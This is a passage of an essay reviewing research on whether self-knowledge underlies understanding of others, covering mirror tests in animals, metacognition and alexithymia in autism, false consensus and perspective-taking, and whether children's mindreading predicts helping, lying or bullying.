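To pass the mark test, an animal may only need to match what it sees in the mirror with what it feels its body doing, which psychologists call kinaesthetic-visual matching. If the figure lifts an arm whenever the animal does, the animal can learn to treat a spot on the figure as a spot on itself. A driver who parks with a rear-view camera similarly learns that the bumper on the screen is hers without learning anything about her own mind. Alain Morin thinks this kind of matching could explain the results. He distinguishes awareness of what others can also see, such as one's looks and movements, from awareness of what they can't, such as one's emotions and motives, and thinks the test might require only the first kind.

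A 2017 study by Liangtang Chang and colleagues supports this reading. Monkeys that had learned through training to link what they saw in a mirror with what they felt on their bodies later showed signs of self-recognition. Such training seems very unlikely to have taught them anything about their own wants or fears.

Kohda, Bshary and colleagues (2023), in *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, tried to rule out matching by using photographs, which don't move. They showed each of ten wrasse pictures of itself, of strangers, and of one fish's face on another's body. Before the fish had experience with a mirror, they attacked their own picture about as often as a stranger's. Afterwards they mostly left alone any picture with their own face, whichever body it had. Six of eight fish also scraped their throats after seeing a photograph of themselves with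 a brown mark on the throat, but none did after seeing a photograph of a familiar neighbour with such a mark.

The team concludes that wrasse have a mental image of their own face, and therefore have the private kind of self-awareness. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the second doesn't follow. Other fish can see a wrasse's face, so the face itself isn't private. The mental image is a mental state, but a fish can be in a mental state without being aware that it is. The team also suggests that wrasse learned to recognise their own faces by extending an ability to recognise other fish. If so, knowledge of others came first, the reverse of the order Gallup and Humphrey propose.

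Whether an animal can tell that it is hungry or afraid matters to the inner eye hypothesis, but mirror tests don't measure this. Rhesus monkeys fail the standard mark test, yet the ones Robert Hampton studied seemed to know when they remembered a picture. If they did, an animal can have some access to its own mind without recognising its face, and tests of memory and confidence would be a better way than mirrors to find out which animals can introspect.

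## Do people who read themselves poorly also read others poorly?

Often they do, but the link is modest, and nobody has shown that one difficulty causes the other. People who struggle to identify their own emotions tend to respond less strongly to other people's. Autistic children are, on average, less accurate than other children about their own knowledge and other people's beliefs. The evidence that autism affects self-knowledge is much weaker in adults.

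If people use self-knowledge to understand others, as Humphrey and Goldman think, those who read themselves poorly should also have trouble reading others. But someone who reads others poorly may still have good self-knowledge. A woman might know her own jealousy well and still miss her brother's because she finds his situation hard to imagine. Someone who reads others well but himself badly would be harder for Humphrey to explain.

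Someone who reads both themselves and others poorly fits Humphrey's hypothesis, but also fits the view of Carruthers and Gopnik that people use the same concepts to understand themselves and others. The tests used to measure these abilities may also explain why the two difficulties occur together. They often require a person to follow a story, remember it and find the right word, so anyone who struggles with these things will do badly on both, even if neither ability depends on the other.

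### Frith and Happé's proposal

Autism is a developmental condition that affects social communication and usually involves intense interests, repetitive behaviour or unusual responses to sound, light and touch. Autistic people differ widely, so group averages are a poor guide to any one of them. In the 1980s psychologists found that autistic children often failed false-belief tests, even when they could follow the story. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Consciousness*, Frith and Happé (1999) proposed that this difficulty with other people's minds extends to one's own. They suggested that some autistic people have thoughts and feelings but can't represent them as thoughts and feelings, so they might not know what they are going to do until they do it.

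Little evidence supported this. In a 1989 study by Josef Perner and colleagues, either the child or the experimenter looked into a box, and the child had to say who knew what was inside. Only 13 of 23 autistic children, whose average age was 13, answered correctly. Those who were right about their own knowledge were also right about the experimenter's, so there was no sign that self-knowledge was easier for them.

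Frith and Happé also worked with the psychologist Russell Hurlburt to study three men with Asperger syndrome, a diagnosis now part of the autism spectrum. Each man carried a beeper that went off at random times, and he noted what was in his mind when it did. Robert, who passed the hardest tests of understanding others, quickly learned to do this. He described, for example, a mental picture of a suspicious car he had just seen from a train. Nelson, who passed some of the hard tests, took four sessions to learn. Peter passed only the simplest tests, and in five sessions he recorded only what he was doing, such as unscrewing a bottle of disinfectant.

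The three men ranked in the same order on introspection as on reading others, but with so few people, that would happen by chance one time in six. Peter also had some access to his own mind. Although he never mastered the beeper task, he could describe a mental image of his chart of the moon's phases when the interviewers asked him about it on the spot.

### Candles in the plaster box

Williams (2010), in *Theory of own mind in autism*, reviewed a larger body of evidence. Two early studies used a version of the crayon-box test and found that autistic children did better on the question about themselves than on the one about another person. Williams pointed out that the experimenters had asked the children what they had said was in the container, which a child can remember without thinking about beliefs. When later experimenters asked what the children had thought was inside, autistic children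 did badly on the question about themselves too.

Williams and Happé then tested children without first having them state their belief. An experimenter pretended to have cut a finger and asked the child to fetch a plaster. The child chose the plaster box from three boxes and found birthday candles in it. Autistic children had more trouble saying what they themselves had thought was in the box than what another person would think. Other children found the two questions equally hard.

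This result is awkward for Humphrey, because children who learned about false beliefs from their own case should not find other people's false beliefs easier to understand than their own. Williams suggests that autistic children often work out rules about behaviour by watching people, and that they have fewer chances to watch themselves. The behaviourist in Humphrey's 1982 story learns about people in much the same way. However, Williams also reports that autistic people tend to remember fewer personal experiences, so the children may have had trouble with memory rather than introspection.

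Another experiment by Williams and Happé relies less on memory. They triggered children's knee-jerk reflexes, then asked the children whether they had meant to move their legs. Autistic children were more likely to say yes than other children of similar age and ability. Those who made this mistake tended to do worse on false-belief tests, even after the researchers allowed for age and verbal ability.

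Autistic children seem to know their own bodies as well as other children do. Most can recognise themselves in a mirror, and in one study the children who failed had an average mental age of only 22 months. Autistic children were also as good as other children at working out which of several moving squares on a screen they controlled with a hidden mouse. These findings support the view that a child can pass the mirror test without knowing much about her own mind.

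Some philosophers think that autistic people's autobiographies show that their self-knowledge is intact. Nichols and Stich cite Temple Grandin, an autistic writer, who remembered deciding as a child that the only way to tell her mother she didn't want to wear a hat was to scream and throw it on the car floor. Williams doubts that such early memories are reliable. In one study he cites, 31% of autistic children and 8% of other children claimed to remember at least one silly event that had not happened, such as helping a lady find a monkey in the park. That is a good reason to be cautious about childhood memories, but not to doubt what autistic adults write about their present experience. Williams accepts that many autistic adults can describe their own minds, and he thinks this fits his view because they also have some understanding of other people's.

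### Knowing when one is right

Tests of confidence depend less on memory because people usually rate a decision they have just made. These tests measure metacognition, which here means judging how well one's own thinking is going. Someone might decide which of two pictures has more dots, then say how sure she is. If she is confident when she is right and doubtful when she is wrong, her metacognition is good, even if she is often wrong.

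Carpenter and Williams (2022), in *A meta-analysis and critical review of metacognitive accuracy in autism*, combined 17 studies of 412 autistic and 453 non-autistic people. On average, autistic people's metacognitive judgments were less accurate by 0.47 standard deviations. The gap was 0.59 for children and 0.27 for adults, and the adult figure is consistent with no difference. Results varied widely between studies, and in one experiment autistic children did much better than the comparison group.

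The gap also depended on what people were asked to judge. The groups did not differ on average in how accurately they predicted whether they would remember something they had just studied. Autistic people were 0.80 standard deviations less accurate at judging whether they would recognise an answer they had failed to recall, although only two studies had tested this. A general difficulty in knowing one's own mind should have affected both judgments.

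Carpenter and Williams suggest that autistic people may catch up by adulthood or find other ways to do the tasks. *Putting Your Money Where Your Mouth Is* (Carpenter, Williams and Nicholson, 2019) provides some evidence for the second possibility. In that study, people bet on their own answers. Autistic adults judged their own accuracy as well as non-autistic adults did but took longer. Yet among students and the general public, people with more autistic traits judged their own accuracy less well.

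More recent studies have even found an advantage for autistic adults. Fazioli, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual meta-uncertainty reveals enhanced calibration of sensory confidence in autism*, asked adults to classify striped patches by their tilt and rate their confidence. Autistic adults tracked their own uncertainty better, by 0.90 standard deviations, in the experiment where people had to adjust their decisions only for how clearly they could see the patch. The groups did not differ in the other two experiments, where people also had to consider how common each category was or how many points it earned.

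The advantage needs replication, since it comes from a comparison of 21 autistic and 30 non-autistic people. The groups also differed in sex, as men made up 41 of the 52 autistic people in the project but 18 of the 93 others. But a 2025 study, *Metacognition and Cognitive Flexibility in Autistic and Neurotypically-Developing Populations*, found a similar advantage. Its autistic participants were worse at mentally rotating shapes but better at judging when they had got it right. In *Facing up to others' emotions* (2022), autistic adults were as good as non-autistic adults at telling when they had recognised someone's emotion correctly.

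People who monitor themselves well but struggle to read others would be a bigger problem for Carruthers's theory than for Humphrey's, which requires only that self-knowledge helps people understand others, not that it guarantees this. However, the striped-patch experiments did not test how well anyone read other minds.

### A distraction that involves other minds

In *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading*, Nicholson, Williams and colleagues (2020) first gave a confidence test to 25 autistic and 25 non-autistic young people, aged about 13 on average and with similar IQs. In each round, participants picked the lighter of two blue patches or the denser of two patterns, then answered "Are you confident?" They won points for a correct choice and lost the same number for a mistake, with 30 points at stake if they had said yes and 10 if they had said no. The two groups were equally good at telling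 the patches apart, but the autistic group's confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right, by 0.67 standard deviations.

The team, which included Carruthers, then tried to create the same difficulty in non-autistic adults. They tested 160 students, some of whom did the confidence test while listening to short phrases and choosing which of two words, such as "uneasy" or "provoked", described the speaker's state of mind. These students could still tell the patches apart, but their confidence was 0.47 standard deviations less accurate than that of students who did only the confidence test.

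To check whether any distraction would have this effect, the team asked 62 other people to judge whether the speaker was male or female. Half of them heard the original phrases, and half heard neutral voices reading phrases with the words in reverse order. Neither group did reliably worse than students who had no second task.

This experiment is more informative than comparing autistic and non-autistic people, because the researchers varied how much people had to think about other minds and saw an effect on self-knowledge. But Nicholson and colleagues admit that choosing between emotion words may take more attention than judging a speaker's sex.

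The result also depends on how they calculated the scores. They divided each person's metacognitive sensitivity by their skill with the patches, which can produce extreme values when that skill is low. Before this step, average sensitivity was 1.76 for students with no second task, 1.13 for those judging a speaker's state of mind, 1.14 for those judging the speaker's sex from the same phrases, and 1.43 for those who heard the phrases reversed. On this measure, judging a speaker's sex seems to have been as disruptive as judging a state of mind. The team had suspected that people might notice the speaker's feelings even when they didn't need to. Either that or ordinary distraction could explain the similar scores.

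Even if reading other minds uses up something that self-knowledge needs, we don't know which ability came first. Nicholson and colleagues accept that the distraction result alone would fit the idea that self-knowledge comes first. They use the results from autistic children to argue against Goldman, who expected autistic people's self-knowledge to be intact. But a supporter of Humphrey could say that autistic people's difficulty reading their own minds causes their difficulty reading others, and Nicholson and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't rule this out.

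### What the standard tests measure

Nicholson and colleagues also gave people two common tests of mindreading. In the first, people watched silent films of moving triangles and scored higher if they described the triangles as having beliefs or intentions. People whose confidence was more accurate tended to score higher, but the correlations were only about 0.25. The second was the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, in which people see photographs of eyes and choose a word for what each pair expresses. Scores on this test did not correlate with how accurate people's confidence was.

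Neither test measures only the ability to understand others. Someone who describes the triangles only as shapes scores low on the films, although he may be able to think about minds when he needs to. The eyes test requires a good vocabulary for emotions. Paul Bloom and Tim German have argued that false-belief tests also require skills besides understanding minds, and that they cover only a small part of that understanding. Autistic and non-autistic people often misread each other, so a low score may not reflect a general inability to understand people.

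Nicholson and colleagues raise a similar doubt about tests of self-knowledge in monkeys. In another version of their task, people chose a triangle for a large bet or a circle for a small one, as monkeys have done in similar experiments. Autistic children bet about as well as the others, and people's skill at betting was unrelated to how accurate their stated confidence was. The team suggests that an easy decision feels good, which makes a large bet attractive even to someone who hasn't considered how certain she is. An earlier study by the same group had similar results when people could skip difficult trials, as Robert Hampton's monkeys could decline a memory test. These results strengthen Carruthers's doubts about the monkeys, although small samples and noisy scores could hide a real link between betting skill and the accuracy of stated confidence.

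### Alexithymia

Alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own emotions, provides a better test of the inner eye hypothesis because Humphrey's argument is strongest for feelings. According to *Alexithymia in Adult Autism Clinic Service-Users*, it affects about 12% of the general population, 50% of autistic people in community samples and 56% to 66% of autistic adults at specialist clinics. Some autistic people seem to identify their own emotions as an onlooker would. *Alexithymia in autism* (2022) cites a study that asked autistic people how they knew they were happy, and some gave answers such as "because I am laughing".

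In 2008 Giorgia Silani and colleagues scanned autistic and non-autistic adults who were rating how unpleasant pictures made them feel. In both groups, people with more alexithymia had less activity in the anterior insula, a region linked to shared pain. The review *The alexithymic brain* describes a 2010 study by Geoffrey Bird and colleagues in which participants saw a coloured arrow when their partner was about to feel pain. The insula again responded less in people with more alexithymia, whether or not they were autistic. Autistic people without alexithymia had normal empathic responses, according to *Emotional language processing in autism spectrum disorders*.

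Bird and Richard Cook proposed in 2013 that the emotional difficulties often attributed to autism come from alexithymia, which many autistic people also have. Several studies support this. *Investigating alexithymia in autism*, a 2019 meta-analysis, cites work in which alexithymia, but not autism, predicted how well people recognised emotion in faces, voices and music. *Alexithymia as a Transdiagnostic Precursor to Empathy Abnormalities* describes a study in which people with high alexithymia saw less pain in faces than other people did.

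But the evidence is mixed. *Relationships between Affect Recognition, Empathy, Alexithymia, and Co-Occurring Conditions in Autism* reports that Punit Shah and colleagues found that an autism diagnosis predicted empathy better than alexithymia did. *The Current View on the Paradox of Pain in Autism Spectrum Disorders* notes that some studies of how autistic people respond to others' pain find unusual brain responses, while others find no difference from non-autistic people. Bird and Cook's account could explain the conflicting results if the studies included different proportions of people with alexithymia.

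The insula results would fit Humphrey's hypothesis, but they are weak evidence for it, since a small response could mean that the arrow didn't hold someone's attention. Sharing another person's distress also differs from recognising it, and research on psychopathy suggests that a person can recognise suffering without being moved by it.

Researchers usually measure alexithymia with questionnaires, which ask people who may be bad at introspection to report how good they are at it. People with a low opinion of their emotional skills could also rate themselves poorly on both awareness of their own feelings and empathy, which would produce a correlation even if the two were unconnected.

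Alexithymia may also be more than one condition. *The Impact of a Novel Mimicry Task for Increasing Emotion Recognition* distinguishes people who have weaker emotional reactions from people who react normally but have trouble interpreting what they feel. If the second group read others poorly, that would be much better evidence for the inner eye hypothesis than the same result in the first group, because the second group has the feelings and lacks only good access to them.

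### Feelings and beliefs

The connection between knowing oneself and knowing others may hold for feelings but not for beliefs. If Bird and Cook are right, an autistic person without alexithymia could find false-belief tests hard and still recognise sadness easily. Cari-lène Mul and colleagues found some support for this division. Alexithymia helped explain why autistic people in their study differed from others in sharing emotions, but not why they differed in understanding another person's point of view. This fits the evidence that people have more direct access to their feelings than to their reasons.

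Other results make the division less clear. *Neuroimaging studies of alexithymia* describes an experiment in which people with alexithymia also did badly at interpreting the moving triangles, a task that involves intentions and beliefs. In Nicholson's second experiment, judging the emotions in a voice seemed to make people worse at knowing whether they had picked the right patch. If this was more than distraction, reading emotions must have something in common with judging one's own knowledge.

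A training experiment could show whether poor access to one's own feelings makes it harder to understand other people's. Researchers could teach people with alexithymia to identify their own emotions, without practice on other people's faces or voices, and then test how well they read others. Humphrey would expect them to improve more than people who spent the same time learning to identify something else, such as bird calls. If they improved only after practice with other people's expressions, poor self-knowledge was probably not the cause of their difficulty.

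## What goes wrong when people model unlike minds on themselves?

People who use themselves as a model tend to overestimate how many others agree with them and how much others know. Trying harder to imagine another person's point of view doesn't usually make their guesses more accurate. Still, someone who knows nothing about a stranger is right to expect him to be a bit like her. She goes wrong when she gives her own case too much weight or applies it to someone very different.

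### When one's own case is good evidence

Suppose a woman has to guess what share of the people in her town would agree to an odd request. If every share from 0% to 100% seems equally likely to her, her best estimate is 50%. She then realises that she would agree herself. A town where 80% of people agree is four times as likely to produce someone like her as a town where 20% do, so she should now give more weight to the higher shares. If p is the share who agree, each possible value of p gets a weight proportional to p, and her new estimate is

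∫p² dp ÷ ∫p dp = 1/3 ÷ 1/2 = 2/3

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. The psychologist Robyn Dawes made this point in 1989, as Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, explain. If k people out of n agree, the general formula is (k + 1)/(n + 2), and the woman starts with a sample of one. Had she refused, her estimate would have been one third. Two sensible people can therefore differ by 33 percentage points just because each has consulted herself. Dawes (1999) argued that it is legitimate to infer how common something is from a single observation, and that psychologists call this a "false consensus effect" when the observation happens to be about oneself.

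The figure of two thirds assumes that the other person comes from the same population. Suppose there is only a probability s that he does, and that otherwise her choice reveals nothing about his. The chance that he would agree is then

s × 2/3 + (1 − s) × 1/2 = 1/2 + s/6

which is 67% if he is certainly from her population, 58% if the odds are even, and 52% if there is one chance in ten. If he tends to want the opposite of what she wants, as a buyer and a seller do about the price, her own preference is evidence against his sharing it. Introspection can't tell her what s is. She has to find out how similar he is by watching him or asking.

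### False consensus

In the experiment that made this bias famous, students decided whether to walk around the Stanford campus wearing a sandwich board that said "Repent" or "Eat at Joe's". According to SPSP, a society of social psychologists, both those who agreed and those who refused thought that a clear majority of other students would choose as they did. Ross, Greene and House, who reported this in *False consensus effect* (1977), claimed that people who make a choice think it is more common than people who reject it do. Even a man who would walk a tightrope between two skyscrapers, and knows that few people would join him, may think it less odd than others do.

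By Dawes's reasoning, a difference between the two groups does not by itself show bias, so Krueger and Clement tested whether people keep relying on themselves when they have better evidence. They asked 222 students to imagine the sandwich-board request and estimate how many people had agreed to it. Students who would have agreed gave estimates about 20 points higher than those who would have refused, which is less than Dawes's formula allows. The students then read about one, three and finally 20 people who had all agreed. By then the gap should have shrunk to about 4 points (22/23 compared with 21/23), but it hardly changed. Students who doubted that the 20 were typical would have had some reason to keep relying on their own choice, so the size of the error is uncertain.

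These results don't come from a general tendency to read too much into small samples. Another 97 students estimated the share of blue chips in an urn, then imagined drawing one blue chip. The best estimate was again two thirds, but three quarters of them stayed at 50%. In a separate experiment, students' own answers to a personality question shifted their estimates by 21 points, while another student's answer shifted them by less than 10. Warning people about the bias didn't remove it, and neither did showing them the correct percentage after every guess.

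Consulting oneself to predict others works for most people because most people are in the majority on most questions. It misleads people with unusual tastes, and SPSP reports that false consensus is much stronger among people in the minority. But some people project too little. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) notes that married couples in a 1987 study by Stephen Hoch would have predicted each other's preferences better if they had simply assumed that they agreed.

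### Knowledge, adjustment and similarity

People also find it hard to ignore what they know when they predict what someone who doesn't know it will do, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. Eyal and her co-authors measured this with a story by Susan Birch and Paul Bloom. Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and goes out. Her sister moves it to a red one and rearranges the containers. Adults estimated the chance that Vicki would look first in each of the four containers. Across four experiments, those given no special instructions gave the red container an average chance of between 21% and 39%, although Vicki had no reason to think the violin was there. Some of this may be ordinary uncertainty about what she would do in a rearranged room. The experiments can't separate the two, because they had no comparison group who didn't know where the violin was.

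Nicholas Epley and colleagues proposed in 2004 that people judge someone else's perspective by starting from their own and adjusting it until the answer seems plausible, so they often stop too soon. This would explain why people rely more on their own perspective when they have little time or attention. In 2013 Diana Tamir and Jason Mitchell reported that people took longer to judge someone's attitude the further it was from their own, as if they were adjusting step by step. But they found this only when people were judging someone similar to themselves.

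People seem to use a different method to model those they consider unlike them. Daniel Ames found that people project their own attitudes onto others who seem similar, and rely on stereotypes for those who don't. This fits Krueger's earlier finding that people projected too much onto the general population and their own sex, but not onto groups they didn't belong to.

This is a sensible policy if people are good judges of similarity, but a surface difference can make them discard a useful model. Storr thought this was the more dangerous mistake. He wrote in 1983 that nuclear war becomes much more likely if Americans assume the Russians are driven by malicious motives that Americans don't share. Whether a stereotype does better than projection depends on how accurate it is. Eyal's team note that someone facing a wild tiger is unlikely to understand it better by ignoring what he has heard about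 tigers.

### Imagining another person's view, or asking for it

Most people expect that imagining themselves in someone else's place will help them understand that person. When Eyal and her co-authors described some of their experiments to 336 people, 68% predicted that participants who did this would be more accurate. In the 25 experiments, doing so had no consistent benefit. Overall, people told to take the other person's perspective were slightly less accurate than people who weren't, by 0.23 standard deviations.

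In the first 15 experiments, people judged strangers. They named the emotion in photographs of faces, eyes or postures, told real smiles from fake ones, or decided who was lying. Those who took the other person's perspective tried harder and took longer, but were 0.26 standard deviations less accurate. The next nine experiments tested people who knew something about each other, such as couples or strangers who had just had a short conversation. They predicted each other's opinions or taste in films, jokes and art. Perspective-taking made their predictions a little less accurate by one measure, with no clear difference by two others.

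The instruction did reduce egocentric errors. In the violin story, people who tried to put themselves in Vicki's shoes thought she was less likely to look in the red container. But people can do better on this task just by relying less on their own knowledge, without understanding Vicki any better. In real life, a person who sets her own opinion aside has to replace it with a guess about the other person, which may be no more accurate.

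The final experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking about it. It involved 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One member of each couple predicted how the other would rate 20 statements, such as one about wanting to spend a year in London or Paris. Some first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about the statements.

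| What people did first | Average error on a seven-point scale | Exactly right, out of 20 | How many they thought they got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special preparation | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about all 20 statements | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Unsurprisingly, people did better after hearing the answers, although they still had to turn a conversation into numbers. More interestingly, they were barely more confident than the others. People who asked about only half the statements improved only on that half. The statements were chosen to be unrelated, so asking might teach people more in ordinary life.

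These results are only weak evidence against Humphrey's hypothesis, because people in the comparison groups were free to use themselves as a model and may have done so. In seven of the experiments, Eyal and colleagues told some participants to assume that the other person saw things exactly as the participants themselves did. This made their predictions much more egocentric but not detectably less accurate. But in the one experiment where people consulted their own feelings while reading faces, they did worse than the comparison group.

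A 2017 study that Eyal's team describe is more favourable to Humphrey. People guessed how someone had felt about a series of emotional pictures, either by watching a video of her face or by looking at the pictures. They were much more accurate when they saw the pictures, presumably because their own reactions resembled hers. But briefly being in a similar situation can mislead. A sighted person who walks around a room in a blindfold may learn what it is like to lose one's sight suddenly, but not what lifelong blindness is like.

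The best way to learn what people think or feel is to ask them, if they can talk and have reason to be honest. Humphrey's argument is about animals that couldn't ask, but could use themselves as a model or watch how others behaved.

### Autistic and non-autistic people

If people understand others by consulting themselves, autistic people should understand each other better than non-autistic people understand them, and vice versa. In a related argument in 2012, the sociologist Damian Milton called the mutual misunderstanding between autistic and non-autistic people the "double empathy problem" and objected to treating it as a defect in one side. There is evidence that non-autistic people contribute to it. In 2016, for example, Elizabeth Sheppard and colleagues found that non-autistic people had trouble reading autistic people's facial expressions.

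Crompton, Ropar and colleagues tested whether the problem disappears when people are alike in *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective* (2020). They had 72 adults pass on a surreal story about a bear in chains of eight, as in the game of telephone. Some chains were all autistic, some were all non-autistic, and some alternated between the two. Out of 30 details, people passed on an average of 13.0 in autistic chains, 12.4 in non-autistic chains and 8.9 in mixed chains. People in mixed chains also reported less rapport than those in non-autistic chains.

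Much of the gap was there from the start, so this is weaker evidence for the double empathy problem than it looks. In the team's regression, the first person in a mixed chain passed on about five fewer details than the first person in a non-autistic chain. After that, mixed chains lost fewer details per person (1.6 compared with 2.2), though they also had fewer left to lose. The team suggested that non-autistic speakers may have simplified the story for an autistic listener. But there were only three mixed chains, so three people who happened to remember little could have had a large effect. Mixed chains still did worse when the team measured everyone against the first person in their chain, but the difference was smaller.

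A larger study did not find the predicted disadvantage. In *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (2025), Crompton, Foster and colleagues tested 311 adults in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas, using chains of six. A journal approved their plan before they collected any data. Each chain passed on a story and a factual passage, and mixed chains did as well as the others on both. For the factual passage, the data favoured, by 125 to 1, a model that left out the type of chain. Autistic chains lost details of the story slightly faster than non-autistic ones, which nobody had predicted. Rapport was again lower in mixed chains than in non-autistic ones, but no higher in autistic chains than in mixed ones.

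The 2025 team suggest that because their sample was more varied than the earlier one, differences in age, gender and ethnicity may have hidden the effect of being autistic or not. That is possible, but the larger study deserves more weight. In both studies, all-autistic groups of adults passed on information about as well as all-non-autistic groups, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that autistic people communicate poorly with everyone.

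Neither study directly tested whether people understood each other's minds, since a listener can repeat what happened to the bear without knowing whether the speaker is bored. Sheppard's finding is more relevant, but people may read faces like their own better because they have seen more of them, not because they use themselves as a model.

### Animals and objects

People also anthropomorphize, attributing human feelings to animals and objects. Humphrey didn't think this was always a mistake. In his magnet example, published by Josephson and Ramachandran, someone who wrongly attributes desire to a magnet can still predict its behavior well, because magnetic force works enough like desire.

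When people model something on themselves, their predictions fail wherever it works differently from them. Someone who thinks a magnet wants to reach another magnet will correctly expect it to move closer. But they may also wrongly expect it to pull harder after a long separation, as a hungry animal tries harder to get food.

With animals it is harder to tell where the likeness ends. A man comes home to a chewed slipper, shouts, and sees his dog cower. He would cower if he felt guilty, so he concludes that the dog feels guilty. But the dog may only be afraid of his voice. Fear probably works in much the same way in dogs and people, whereas guilt requires some idea of having done wrong. The dog would cower at his shouting in either case, so to tell which it feels, he would have to see how it behaves after it chews a slipper but before he finds out.

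## Does skill at reading minds make people cooperative?

Skill at reading minds makes people only slightly more cooperative, on average. Children who read minds well tend to help others a little more, but also to lie a little more. Some adults understand well what other people think and feel, and exploit those people anyway. Mindreading helps people cooperate when they already want to, or when they expect to gain from it.

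### Barlow and Humphrey on why people are social

Humphrey never thought that understanding others was enough to make an animal kind, since the same skill also helps it double-cross them. In 1976 he treated sympathy as a separate trait. He thought it probably helped animals survive, but admitted that nobody had worked out its role in detail.

Horace Barlow proposed that consciousness plays a more direct part in cooperation. In his chapter of Josephson and Ramachandran's edited volume, he argued that introspection is a poor guide to what consciousness is for. Pain makes an animal protect itself, but pain doesn't feel protective. Love leads people to have children, but a man in love doesn't talk about a woman's fertility. Barlow suspected that consciousness likewise serves a purpose that the conscious person doesn't notice.

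Barlow called consciousness "Nature's trick" to chain a person "to the herd". He thought people value being conscious above everything else, but can be conscious only while they are communicating with someone or rehearsing what they might say. On this theory, a woman walking alone is conscious of the view because she is preparing to describe it to a friend. She can't check that the friend she imagines still resembles the real one, so she eventually looks for company. She can also say only what her listeners will understand and tolerate. Since Barlow thought that important new decisions have to be conscious, other people's tastes and prejudices would influence what she decides even when they aren't there.

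Humphrey thought consciousness makes an animal better at dealing with its companions, whereas Barlow thought it makes the animal want companions. Humphrey compared Barlow's version of consciousness to group sex, a pleasure that nobody can have alone, and denied that people needed any such trick to make them sociable. Barlow replied that people often recognise hunger or jealousy in others unconsciously and respond just as sensibly as they would if they were aware of it. He thought awareness was useful mainly because it lets a person say "I see you are hungry" as well as hand over food.

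Ramachandran objected that we are conscious of far more than we could want to tell anyone, such as dozens of shades of green. Barlow answered that someone choosing paint might well ask for a tint that was "less bluey, more olive". This is a fair reply, but it shows how hard Barlow's theory would be to refute. Almost any experience might be worth mentioning to somebody, and he could describe any solitary thought as a rehearsal.

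Even if Barlow was right, people who want company may not treat others well. A confidence trickster, for example, may love conversation. Barlow's point about imagined listeners is a more promising explanation of cooperation, since someone might drop a selfish plan after imagining what her friends would say. But a gang member who imagines what the gang would say might become more willing to hurt an outsider.

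### Helping and lying in childhood

*Theory of mind and prosocial behavior in childhood* (Imuta, Henry and colleagues, 2016) combined 76 studies of 6,432 children aged 2 to 12. Children who did better on tests of mindreading tended to behave more prosocially, but the correlation was only .19. If both scores follow a bell curve, a child who is above average at mindreading has about a 56% chance of being above average in prosocial behaviour, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The link was similar for helping, cooperating and comforting, and for tests about thoughts and tests about emotions.

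Lying is linked to mindreading about as strongly as helping is. In *Lying and Theory of Mind*, Lee and Imuta (2021) found a correlation of .23 across 81 studies of 7,826 children. The correlation was about the same for selfish lies and lies meant to benefit someone else. These correlations don't show that mindreading causes helping or lying, because good language skills might help a child do better on mindreading tests and also comfort or deceive people.

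Two training experiments provide better evidence about causes. In *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, Ding, Wellman and colleagues (2015) started with a game of hide-and-seek. The Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie* explains that a child of about three hid a candy under one of two cups while the experimenter's eyes were closed. The experimenter then asked where it was and looked wherever the child pointed, so the child could keep the candy only by pointing to the wrong cup. The team selected 42 children who told the truth ten times in a row, losing the candy each time.

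Half of the training was designed to teach children about minds and included a version of the crayon-box test. The other children practised reasoning about quantities. After six sessions, the children who had learned about minds lied in about six rounds out of ten and the others in fewer than two, according to South Carolina Public Radio (2015). The difference lasted for more than a month.

Children who finally misled the experimenter may simply have learned how to play her game, since misleading her was the only way to win. The result therefore doesn't show that the training made them less cooperative in general. It is also unclear which part of the training mattered. In *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021) tested 97 children three times over about eight months. Children who understood that people can want different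 things, or that people don't know what they haven't seen, later lied more. Understanding false beliefs did not predict later lying, even though a lie is an attempt to create a false belief.

The second training experiment temporarily made children more likely to tell white lies. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, gave nine- and ten-year-olds a disappointing present and asked whether they liked it. They then trained 66 children who had admitted that they didn't. About half read and discussed stories about misunderstandings, persuasion, bluffs and jokes, and the rest discussed stories about physical events. Two weeks after the training, the children who had discussed minds were more likely than the others to pretend to like a poor present, but the effect had gone six months later.

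In this study, one student teacher taught all the children in the first group and another taught all those in the second. If the first teacher was more polite or likeable, that might explain the result. But the two experiments together suggest that children use what they learn about minds for the purpose at hand, whether winning candy or sparing someone's feelings. Gao and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which training children to be more empathetic did not lead them to tell polite lies more often. Telling a polite lie seems to depend more on knowing how the giver will feel than on sharing the feeling.

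Age may change how people use their mindreading skill. In *A Mind-Reader Does Not Always Have Deontological Moral Judgments and Prosocial Behavior*, a stranger asked children and adolescents to do an extra task and made it clear that they could refuse. Better mindreaders were more likely to help among the children but less likely among the adolescents. Perhaps the adolescents who understood the stranger better were also more confident that nobody would mind if they refused.

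### Are bullies good at reading minds?

In 1999, Jon Sutton, Peter Smith and John Swettenham challenged the popular idea that bullies are stupid and clumsy. They read stories to 193 children aged seven to ten and asked what the characters thought or felt. Classmates had identified which children led the bullying, joined in, were victims or defended victims. The ringleaders understood the stories better than the children in any of the other roles. Sutton suggested that ringleaders grasped social situations better than emotions, and that this made them cold and effective.

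A much larger study seems to contradict this. In *A prospective longitudinal study of children's theory of mind and adolescent involvement*, Shakoor, Jaffee and colleagues (2012) followed 2,232 British twins. Children who did badly on mindreading tests at age five were more likely to be involved in bullying at 12. Those who became bullies had scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower than children who stayed out of bullying. The gap was similar for victims and larger for children who were both.

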